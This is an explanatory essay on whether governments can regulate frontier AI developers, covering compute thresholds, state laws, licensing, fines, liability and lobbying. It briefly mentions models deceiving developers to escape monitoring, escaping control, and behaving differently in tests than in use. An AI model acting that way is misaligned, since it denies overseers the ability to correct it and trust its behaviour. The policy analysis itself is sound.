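# Can Governments Regulate Frontier AI Developers? Safety Rules, Lobbying and Regulatory Capture

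## What it means to regulate frontier AI developers

Frontier AI regulation means binding rules, some in force and many only proposed, for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The rules aim mainly to prevent severe harm to the public, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early case for such rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that the industry could not adequately police itself, and that governments would have to set safety standards, see how companies develop their models, and enforce compliance. By late 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, and the European Union had rules for the largest models. The US Congress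 was considering several bills but had passed none.

### The companies, and how laws identify them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the frontier to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI leaders in 2021; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. In autumn 2026, the news overview *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* gave Anthropic's latest valuation as $965 billion and OpenAI's as $852 billion.

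Few companies develop frontier models because training one takes an enormous amount of computation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the number of companies capable of a frontier training run at "only a few", each doing one or two a year. A small group is easier for a regulator to watch, but it also means that each firm has a lot at stake in any single rule.

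Laws need a test that a company can apply to itself, and most use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps), including any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, while the EU AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

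Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before they train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the figure. But *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A training threshold also misses the computation that developers increasingly use when a model answers a question. Company-level tests such as revenue can overlook a small firm with a powerful model, and the California report gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They can also catch a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

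### Why a firm may spend too little on safety

An externality is a cost of a firm's activity that falls on people outside the firm and its customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can spend $20 million on an extra round of testing that would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An accident would cost the firm $500 million in lost business and repairs, and would cost outsiders $9.5 billion. The testing is worth $5 million to the firm (1 percent of $500 million), which is $15 million less than its price, but it is worth $100 million to the firm and outsiders combined (1 percent of $10 billion). A firm that considers only its own finances will therefore skip testing that the public would want.

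Making the firm pay for the whole $10 billion would make the testing worthwhile for it, provided it could pay. If it had only $1 billion in assets, it could lose no more than that, so the testing would be worth only $10 million to it and it would still skip the testing. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Schuett and colleagues think that harm from frontier AI could exceed what developers can pay in compensation.

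The second difficulty is information asymmetry. The regulated firm knows more about its product and its risks than the regulator does. Brundage and colleagues argue that customers mostly cannot tell which developer has paid for extra testing, so a careful developer bears that cost while a less careful rival makes similar claims more cheaply. If customers could tell, some would pay more for the careful developer's model, and the market would partly make up for what the regulator doesn't know. Regulators even rely on developers to report their training compute, the figure that decides whether a law applies. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying it.

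Unregulated firms may still spend money on safety. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, publish safety policies and bring in outside evaluators, and business customers give them some reason to. The economic argument implies that firms will spend too little, but it doesn't establish the size of the shortfall, which depends on how much of the harm would fall on outsiders and how much of the firm's care its customers can observe.

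### Regulated markets and the alternatives

In a regulated market, private firms compete to build and sell AI under binding safety rules that a public authority enforces. Aviation, banking and medicines work roughly this way. For AI, there are five main alternatives, which governments can combine with a regulated market or with one another.

- Voluntary commitments leave companies to promise safety measures that no authority can compel, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.
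- Court liability alone sets no safety rules in advance and relies on the prospect of lawsuits to make firms careful.
- Private governance hands the setting and checking of standards to bodies such as auditors, insurers and industry associations.
- A public project has the state build frontier AI itself, or take a controlling part in a partnership that does.
- A halt forbids some or all further development, whether of "superintelligence" or of AI systems that improve their own successors.

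Every one of these options that relies on law has to define what it covers, as compute thresholds do for the regulated market. That includes a halt, which may look like the simplest to write into law. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is wary of new regulation in general, asks what a ban on self-improvement would cover. A programmer who uses an AI coding tool to speed up a training pipeline is already, in a small way, using AI to improve AI.

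### The instruments

Disclosure rules require a company to publish or hand over information. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new model. Incident reporting rules require a company to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

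Both instruments depend on the company's own account. In a third-party audit, a body outside both the company and the government checks that account. Auditors can establish more when they have more access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

A licence requires the company to satisfy the regulator before it acts. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to release a model, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one. For development licences, they cite the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights. They would require licences only for activities that evidence suggests could cause large-scale harm and for which weaker measures look inadequate.

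The remaining instruments make a firm pay or stop its product. Liability makes a firm compensate the people it has harmed. A fine punishes a breach of the rules, even if nobody was harmed. An order to withdraw a product or delay its release removes the danger directly, and much depends on who may issue it and on what evidence. This power can be narrow, as in a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

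### From statute to spending

A rule makes people safer only once it changes what a company does, and it has to pass through several stages before that happens. One example is New York's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and put it into practice, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first stage is the statute. Legislators decide whom the rule covers, what it requires and what the penalties are for breaking it. Companies can influence them by lobbying, by spending on elections, or by supplying the text of a bill, as Anthropic has done in Washington. Bills also change before they become law. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final act places no such duty on developers. The analysis and the act do not show who wanted the requirement removed.

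Next comes the detailed rule or standard, which turns the statute's general words into requirements that a compliance department can follow. New York gave this work to a new office, DIGIT, inside its Department of Financial Services. Even administrative details such as filing deadlines can shift control at this stage. New York and California both require developers to submit recurring summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the New York department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines, whereas the California act lets a developer propose a different "reasonable schedule".

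Fewer people watch this stage than watch a vote, and regulators need technical help that the companies are well placed to give. SB 53 requires a state department to hear from industry, among others, when it reviews the definition of a frontier developer each year. Such consultation is ordinary, and its fairness depends on who is included. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had read the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, while most open-source developers had not.

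According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, DIGIT will then review the frameworks that companies submit, with help from a new evaluation centre at Binghamton University. Companies can influence this review because they write the frameworks and run most of the tests. The California act also lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish, though they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Few people have the skills to read such documents critically, and companies and governments recruit from the same small group. The contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, record one writer's move to Anthropic, an adviser's to OpenAI, and another writer's to the California agency that receives incident reports. These moves illustrate the shared recruitment but don't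 prove bias.

If the inspectors find a breach, the state can seek a penalty. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. A company can contest the penalty in court or negotiate a settlement. It can also ask Congress to preempt the state law, which means overriding it with federal law. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

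The last stage is the firm's own budget. The developer in the earlier example saves $15 million by skipping its extra testing. A $3 million fine would not change that decision even if detection were certain, unless bad publicity or repeated violations added to the cost. Also, where a company writes its own framework, skipping the testing is a breach only if the company promised the testing in that framework. Schuett and colleagues warn that highly specific rules encourage box-ticking, so a firm that does respond may spend the money on paperwork. It may also rearrange its work to stay outside the definition, for instance by splitting a training run across reporting boundaries.

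### Two questions about any rule

Whether governments can regulate frontier AI developers depends on whether a good rule would work if a government enforced it, and whether such a rule can be adopted and stay in force. The first question concerns inspection, penalties and budgets, and its evidence comes from industries that already have strong rules. The second concerns legislatures, agencies and the pressure on them. People who doubt regulation often consider only one of these questions but argue as though they had settled both.

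Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers above a compute threshold to report to the federal government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the order showed that such reporting is administratively workable, although nobody tested whether it would work against a company determined to mislead the government. The order lasted about fifteen months before a new one revoked it in January 2025.

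The two questions are still connected, because a rule that works costs the firm money. In the example, a rule that forced the extra testing would leave the developer $15 million worse off, so the developer could rationally spend up to that amount to stop it. It would have no such reason to fight a rule without effect. This suggests that mild rules will pass more easily than strict ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, finds that in the states the most demanding bills did fail, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

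Industry pressure could explain this, and so could legislators' own caution. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about who asked for which changes to particular bills, and how the text read before and after.

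## The arguments for and against relying on regulated markets

People who want binding safety rules for private AI developers face critics on two sides. Some economists and policy writers expect government rules to do more harm than good. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think rules for private companies are too weak to prevent one and want a halt or public control instead.

### The case for rules

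One argument for regulation is that markets underprice large harms. Outsiders would suffer most of the damage from a disaster, so developers will take more risk than the public would accept unless a public authority sets a minimum standard.

Anderljung and colleagues made this case in 2023 and explained why the harm is hard to contain once a model exists. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, and users keep finding ways around safeguards. Models can also spread beyond the people given access to them. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted it on public websites within a week. Brundage and colleagues restated the economic argument in 2026. Even Ball, who opposes a central regulator, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a sound system must make developers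 bear a meaningful share of the costs they impose on others.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments would do better. Defending his essay on the forum LessWrong, he argued that firms handle distant costs better than politicians. A retiring farmer won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician near the end of a final term has no such incentive. He grants that firms' incentives are badly wrong in some important ways, but questions whether governments can improve them. However, the farmer owns the soil, while a developer's share price reflects future harm to others only as far as investors expect the developer to pay for it. Investors therefore have little reason to count the deaths of strangers in full. The argument for rules would be considerably weaker if a developer's market value fell by close to the full damage whenever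 its product injured outsiders.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the industry. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest producer has the lowest average cost. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Customers with few alternatives can't punish a careless supplier, so Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the leading developers somewhat like electricity or water companies, with standards for safety and reliability. They add that concentration could have a benefit, since a dominant firm under little pressure from rivals might release products more slowly and spend more on safety. In late 2026, however, several developers were still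 competing at the frontier.

Another argument is that an agency can feasibly monitor the industry because so few firms can afford the hardware. Ball agrees on this point. He considers frontier development "relatively legible to the law" without a large expansion of government, and thinks monitoring it would show the state what many other people will soon be able to do.

How much supervising a few companies can achieve depends heavily on the delay between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its appearance in a model that anyone can download. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400 percent a year and expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. At that rate, something that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Supervision would then allow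 time to prepare defences, but it wouldn't give permanent control. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that if millions of actors could build such models, governments might have to concentrate on dangerous uses and on protection against them.

Supporters also argue that regulation preserves the benefits of better models, which a halt would give up, and competition between developers, which a single public project would give up. Rules aimed at the most dangerous activities leave companies free to compete over everything else. Anderljung and colleagues tentatively suggest that such rules could even help smaller firms, which could build on a frontier model with more confidence once its developer had dealt with the main hazards.

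There is evidence that legal burdens can discourage invention. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. We can't judge from patent counts whether the lost inventions were worth more than the injuries avoided, but the size of the fall is a reason for concern. If rules strict enough to prevent a catastrophe also kept new firms from developing frontier AI, a regulated market would lose much of its advantage over a public project.

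### Objections from the market side

Regulators can write useful rules in advance only if they have some idea of what will go wrong, and the economist John Cochrane argues that they rarely do. Nobody foresaw the social effects of the printing press or the internet, and he thinks attempts to steer such changes have often been misguided or harmful. He would rather rely on competition and the rule of law than on rules written before problems appear.

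Ball points out that legislators and officials set many compute thresholds before "reasoning" models arrived. These models gain much of their ability from additional training after the main run, so many of the thresholds would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. He also expects public agencies to be slow to adopt the AI tools they would need for the job. Congress may also underfund them, even when both parties support their work. In 2025 he described the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that enforces export controls on AI chips, as underfunded and dependent on outdated computer systems.

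These are good reasons to doubt detailed rules written far in advance, but weaker reasons to doubt a duty to investigate. A regulator does not have to predict each danger itself if it can require developers to look for dangers and let outside experts check, as Anderljung and colleagues propose. Cochrane's historical examples concern changes that unfolded over years or decades, which left time to respond. On staffing, Ball himself notes that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, recruited capable people despite government pay. An agency that regularly found dangerous abilities that developers had missed would largely answer the objection.

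Another worry is that a rule may outlive the technology it was written for. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI*, a newsletter essay, gives the example of the National Environmental Policy Act, the American law on environmental reviews that took effect in 1970. According to the essay, the law's costs were obvious almost from the start, yet serious efforts at reform are recent. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

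Industries can also lock themselves into bad practice without a safety regulator. Gans cites research by Bryan on nuclear power, where military criteria shaped early technical choices that the industry then kept, with some loss of safety and efficiency. President Biden's reporting requirement had the opposite weakness, because it did not last long. The objection about lock-in applies mainly to statutes, which are harder to remove than executive orders. Legislators can reduce the risk by requiring regular reviews, as California does for its definition of a frontier developer. Whether that is enough depends on how often officials actually revise the technical requirements compared with how often developers change their methods.

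Compliance costs can favour large companies over small ones. A hypothetical rule that cost every developer $5 million a year would take 0.05 percent of a $10 billion budget, but 5 percent of a $100 million budget. The obvious remedy is to exempt small firms, and California's revenue threshold exempts them from its heavier duties. But Ball points out that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as the frontier advances, including some that can't easily comply. He therefore prefers rules that identify particular companies to rules that identify particular models.

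Large companies may also seek such rules to hurt rivals, which is one form of regulatory capture. Ball thinks this has been unusual among technology companies in recent decades. A fair test would compare the change in how many new firms reach the frontier after a rule takes effect with the trend in places without the rule. But there are so few firms at the frontier that this test could take years to produce an answer.

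Ball's more distinctive objection is that every industry AI threatens, including schools, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies, would have reason to lobby a central AI regulator. They might ask it, for example, to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Because one agency would have authority over a general-purpose technology, any of these groups could slow the technology down by influencing that agency. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. Instead of a central regulator, he proposes competing private bodies, authorised by the government, that developers could choose to join in return for protection from some lawsuits.

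Others fear that governments would misuse the power to regulate AI. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that very strong regulation had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, because it could lead to totalitarian rule or put AI in the hands of governments that were worse than companies at making it safe. Anderljung and colleagues also list abuse of power by corrupt or authoritarian governments among the risks of their proposal.

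Others reply that power will concentrate somewhere in any case. Another participant, Wei Dai, argued that advanced AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and supported a pause partly for that reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, wanted developers to report their most advanced internal systems to the public, so that nobody could run a secret project. Such a rule gives officials little power to abuse. The risk of abuse therefore depends largely on what a particular statute allows. A lawyers' association seeking protection from competition would gain little from an agency that can only demand tests for biological weapons risks, but a great deal from one that can block any model "in the public interest".

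### Relocation, China and the Brussels effect

Critics of strict rules often warn that developers will move abroad to escape them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments could apply rules to any model used in their territory, wherever the developer trained it. A company that moved its offices from San Francisco to Singapore would then still have to comply in order to sell in California.

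Companies sometimes follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards, which spread beyond its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply European Union rules worldwide although no treaty obliges them to. She argues that this requires a large market and a regulator willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one global product than a separate version for each market.

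Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. People are unlikely to move abroad to use a different chatbot. A developer can train a model once and sell it in many countries, so a rule about security during training or tests before release would probably affect the version that everyone gets. Rules about the finished product are easier to confine to one country, because a company can add a filter for customers there, leave out a feature, or stop serving the country. The effect is weakest for models that a developer uses only internally, because a foreign regulator has no sales to block. California can regulate a laboratory in San Francisco directly, but would lose that power if the laboratory moved.

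Whether developers move research or training after a rule takes effect is much stronger evidence than whether they threaten to leave while legislators are still debating a bill. A company has reason to make that threat even if it doesn't intend to go.

The argument about China can hold even if no company moves. Its premises are that Chinese developers are close behind American ones, that American rules slow only American developers, and that losing the lead would be worse than the accidents the rules prevent. A Chinese company that sold its models in the United States could face the same rules, but American law would not apply to its work for customers in China or for the Chinese state.

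A four-week delay to each American release for safety testing would erase most of a six-week lead but little of a one-year lead. Some rules could also protect a lead. A rival that steals a finished model gets the result of the whole training run, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that licences could require developers to guard against such theft. They quote Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who supported licensing partly because it would let the government stop powerful models from being freely shared with America's competitors. The China argument is therefore strongest against slow approval procedures and weakest against security requirements. Judging it for a particular rule requires knowing how far behind Chinese developers are and how many weeks the rule adds.

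A country would lose much more of its lead by halting AI development alone than by requiring testing. This is one reason people who want a halt usually ask for an international treaty.

### When one accident is too many

Safety rules in many industries come from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the regulator changes the rules for other aircraft. The irreversibility objection is that this method fails if the first serious accident can't be undone. A regulator would learn little of use from a model that had permanently escaped human control, or from a pandemic that a model had helped someone start. If there is also no way to show beforehand that a more capable model is safe, companies should not build one under rules that the government plans to improve as it goes along.

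Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, are among the best-known advocates of this view and call for an international halt. A 2023 open letter, which Gans quotes, asked for less, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write safety protocols that would make such systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

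The other main proposal is public control. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo described the most ambitious version, a single United Nations project in which a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run. He would also have welcomed a pause, although he thought the companies were too powerful to let one happen. A pause appealed to him because it was simple, and he thought companies could more easily corrupt complicated rules.

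Defenders of regulated markets can reply that governments can set rules before an accident happens. Anderljung and colleagues propose standards that include risk assessments before training and before release. They also suggest limiting how much more computing power a developer may use to train a new model than was used for the largest model already known to be safe, so that any surprises are smaller. A developer would have to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, so it could not publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) until doing so appeared safe.

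This reply brings the two sides closer than they may seem, because an authority that refused every licence until a developer had proved its model safe would in effect impose a halt. They still disagree about how much proof to demand and whether anyone can supply it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that testing a general-purpose model exhaustively is nearly impossible, and that models can behave differently in tests than in use.

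The alternatives also have problems. A public project removes commercial pressure but doesn't solve the technical problem, so it too could make an irreversible mistake. A halt might bind only some developers. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion worried about a "selective pause" that exempted either governments or the largest companies, and Kokotajlo cited the danger of exempting the largest companies as part of his reason for leaving OpenAI.

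Delay also does harm, which another participant, Matthew Barnett, tried to estimate. About 0.7 percent of the world's people die each year. If advanced AI could have saved all of them, a one-year pause would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit people alive today. Kokotajlo believed that a one-year pause at the right moment would reduce it by ten points or more. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent and doubted that a pause would reduce it by that much. His assumption that AI would prevent every death favors the case against a pause. Apart from the death rate, all these numbers are personal guesses.

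The irreversibility objection is strong against a system that relies mainly on lawsuits and fines, because these come after the harm. How strong it is against licensing depends on whether small failures come before large ones and are similar enough for regulators to learn from them. If models show warning signs while people can still correct them, regulators could improve the rules gradually, somewhat as they do in aviation. But that approach will not protect anyone if a model can seem safe in every test until it is capable of irreversible harm.

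### How fast to adopt a technology that may be harmful

Economists have studied part of this problem by modeling how quickly a society should adopt a technology whose dangers it doesn't yet know. The leading models imply different speeds because they are based on different assumptions about learning.

In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, people learn simply by waiting. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store. If it does, the disaster arrives at random, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, however few sectors have adopted the technology. A sector should switch when:

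*extra output today > probability that the technology is dangerous × rate at which a disaster would arrive × probability of being unable to switch back × value of the resulting future losses*

One example starts with a 20 percent probability that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and a sector that has adopted the technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. The probability of danger falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. Sectors should therefore switch gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

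Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that damage grows with capability, as it would if people misused the technology. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so a short delay matters less. The result depends on damages being large, a condition they state in the journal version (2024).

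In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage to others. The remedies are taxes that vary by sector or a temporary ban in the sectors where the technology could do most harm, both of which are forms of regulated market. The paper adds that faster adoption could become the best course if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

Gans assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, has a 28 percent chance of being harmful, and does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. (These figures are invented and ignore the lower value of future benefits.) The expected result of one period of full use is 1 − (0.28 × 4), a loss of 0.12, so nobody should adopt the technology if there is no chance to learn.

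If people can abandon the technology once it proves harmful, rapid adoption is the better choice. Full use in the first period still loses 0.12 on average, but it shows whether the technology is safe. There is a 72 percent chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which adds 0.72, for a total expected gain of 0.60. If people can't go back, full adoption loses an average of 0.12 in each period. The best course is then to begin with a little over two fifths of full use and expand only if no harm appears, for an expected gain of about 0.03.

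Gans compares the two kinds of learning in general terms. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without a chance to learn more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn about harm | If they can abandon the technology | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may adopt some |
| In a laboratory, or by waiting | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

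Frontier AI fits neither assumption neatly. Anderljung and colleagues report that releasing models to groups of users has been an important way of finding their abilities and weaknesses, and they quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that some abilities are discovered only after a million people have used a model. This supports Gans, but a developer can withdraw a model only while it controls access, which it no longer does once the weights are published or stolen. Together the economic models favour early but limited release through a service that the developer can switch off, and much more caution about anything it can't take back. They are less useful for deciding whether to allow a training run, because they describe the spread of a finished technology, and an AI model that escaped during development would do its damage before adoption began.

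The amount of damage can also matter more than both assumptions. In another paper, Gans finds that the best regulatory approach depends critically on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits. In the invented example, if the damage is 4, trying a technology that people can later abandon is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below 40 percent. If the damage is 1,000, the probability has to be below about 0.2 percent, because abandoning the technology prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done.

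## How penalties, liability and licences change safety spending

A company that cares only about profit will obey a safety rule if breaking it would cost more. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. For a firm that cares only about the average result and not about the spread of possible results, this gives a simple condition for obeying:

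*chance of punishment × penalty > what the firm saves by not complying*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion can save €400 million by leaving out a safeguard. The law caps the fine at 3 percent of turnover (€600 million), and the authority has a 30 percent chance of detecting and punishing the breach. The expected fine is at most €180 million, so the developer gains at least €220 million on average by breaking the rule. To deter it, the authority would have to raise the chance of punishment above two thirds (400 ÷ 600), or legislators would have to raise the cap above €1.33 billion (400 ÷ 0.3), about 6.7 percent of turnover.

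AI laws and bills also set caps as fixed sums. The table applies two of these caps to the same developer, treating a dollar as equal to a euro.

| Maximum penalty | Expected fine at a 30% chance | What would outweigh a saving of 400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | 180 million | A chance of punishment above two thirds |
| 1 million per violation | 0.3 million per violation | More than 1,333 violations |
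| 1 million per day | 0.3 million per day | A breach lasting more than 1,333 days, or about three years and eight months |

When a fine is a fixed sum per violation or per day, the total depends largely on how the law counts violations and days. A missing safeguard might count as one violation, or as one for every model that lacks it. A daily fine that starts with the breach can grow large before anyone notices the breach. If it starts only when the authority sends a notice, a developer that then acts quickly will pay almost nothing.

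The 30 percent in the example includes the chance of losing in court. An authority that finds half of all breaches and wins 60 percent of its cases punishes 30 percent of breaches. Precise rules help the authority win because there is less to argue about. Schuett and colleagues agree that specific rules are easier to enforce, but recommend starting with broad principles for frontier AI because specific rules would quickly go out of date. They want regulators and outside experts to supervise developers closely in the meantime, which would make up for some of the lost deterrence.

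A government may save money by inspecting less often and raising fines, since inspectors must be paid and a larger fine costs very little to impose. In Becker's model, this deters offenders just as well if they care only about the average result, because halving the chance of punishment while doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged. But if the chance of punishment in the example were 1 percent, the fine would have to be €40 billion, twice the developer's yearly turnover. Becker also cites studies of seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary, in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the sentence did. Company directors may respond differently, but these studies don't support relying on rare, very large fines.

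### Orders and licences

A developer that only pays a fine keeps the €400 million it saved by omitting the safeguard. If the authority also orders it to install the safeguard, it loses that saving too, for a total loss of €1 billion. A 40 percent chance of punishment is then enough to deter it, instead of two thirds. American environmental enforcement relies heavily on such orders. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 2011 fiscal year required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times the $168 million they had to pay in fines.

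An order to withdraw the product can cost a developer even more. Suppose the model in the example earns €3 billion a year in profit and the authority would take it off the market for six months. The developer would lose €1.5 billion. At a 30 percent chance, the expected loss is €450 million, which is enough to deter the developer without any fine.

The threat of withdrawal is weaker if the developer doubts that officials will carry it out. If it expects them to withdraw the model in only half of the cases they win, the expected loss from withdrawal falls to €225 million. Adding the expected fine of €180 million gives €405 million, which barely exceeds the saving. Officials have good reason to hesitate. Becker points out that a fine only moves money from one party to another, while imprisonment also costs the rest of society. Withdrawing a model resembles imprisonment because it also hurts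 the customers who rely on it. A developer may therefore have less reason to fear a withdrawal order if it has more customers.

Under a licensing system, the developer cannot earn anything until the authority approves its application. In the example, each day of waiting costs the developer about €8.2 million, so seven weeks of delay cost as much as the safeguard. The developer therefore has a strong reason to send convincing evidence with its first application. The authority also examines every application, whereas an inspector may visit only some firms.

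However, a licensing office that notices the missing safeguard only 30 percent of the time catches no more offenders than the inspectors did. Waiting for a licence also costs a careful developer as much as a careless one, so a slow office is expensive without making anyone safer. A licence to release a model comes too late if the danger arises during training or internal use.

### Damages after an accident

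Liability involves the same kind of calculation, but the payment depends on the harm done. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

Both rules are less effective when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that plans a nuclear power station that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the station when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

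Shavell shows that a negligence rule can still produce proper care when strict liability no longer does. In the earlier example, a developer can spend $20 million on testing to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The developer itself would suffer $500 million of the damage. If its assets are $1.5 billion, full liability for an accident would bankrupt it.

Under strict liability, a developer that skips the testing has an expected loss of $30 million (2 percent of $1.5 billion). Testing costs $20 million and leaves an expected loss of $15 million, for a total of $35 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, a developer that has done the testing owes outsiders nothing. Its total falls to $25 million, made up of the $20 million for testing and an expected loss of $5 million from damage to its own business. That is less than the $30 million it expects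 to lose by skipping the testing, so it tests. In this example, the developer tests under strict liability only if its assets exceed $2 billion, but under negligence the threshold is $1.25 billion.

The advantage depends on whether a court can define proper care. Schuett and colleagues describe many AI safety practices as still new, so a judge may have no accepted standard to apply. Negligence also leaves victims to bear any harm that happens despite proper care, so a developer may train more models, or more dangerous ones, than it would if it had to pay for all the harm.

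*Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for the EPA, includes some evidence from real firms. Grant and Jones found that chemical plants that were subsidiaries released toxic chemicals at higher rates than other chemical plants. This fits the theory, since the law often protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, though subsidiaries may also differ in other ways. Stafford found that strict liability laws in American states had no consistent effect on violations of hazardous waste rules.

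Even the largest AI developers might be unable to pay for the worst disasters. Investors value some of them at hundreds of billions of dollars, and they could pay for most accidents. But those valuations reflect the profits that investors expect, and a disaster could destroy much of that value just when victims needed the money. The damage from a pandemic could also exceed the value of any company.

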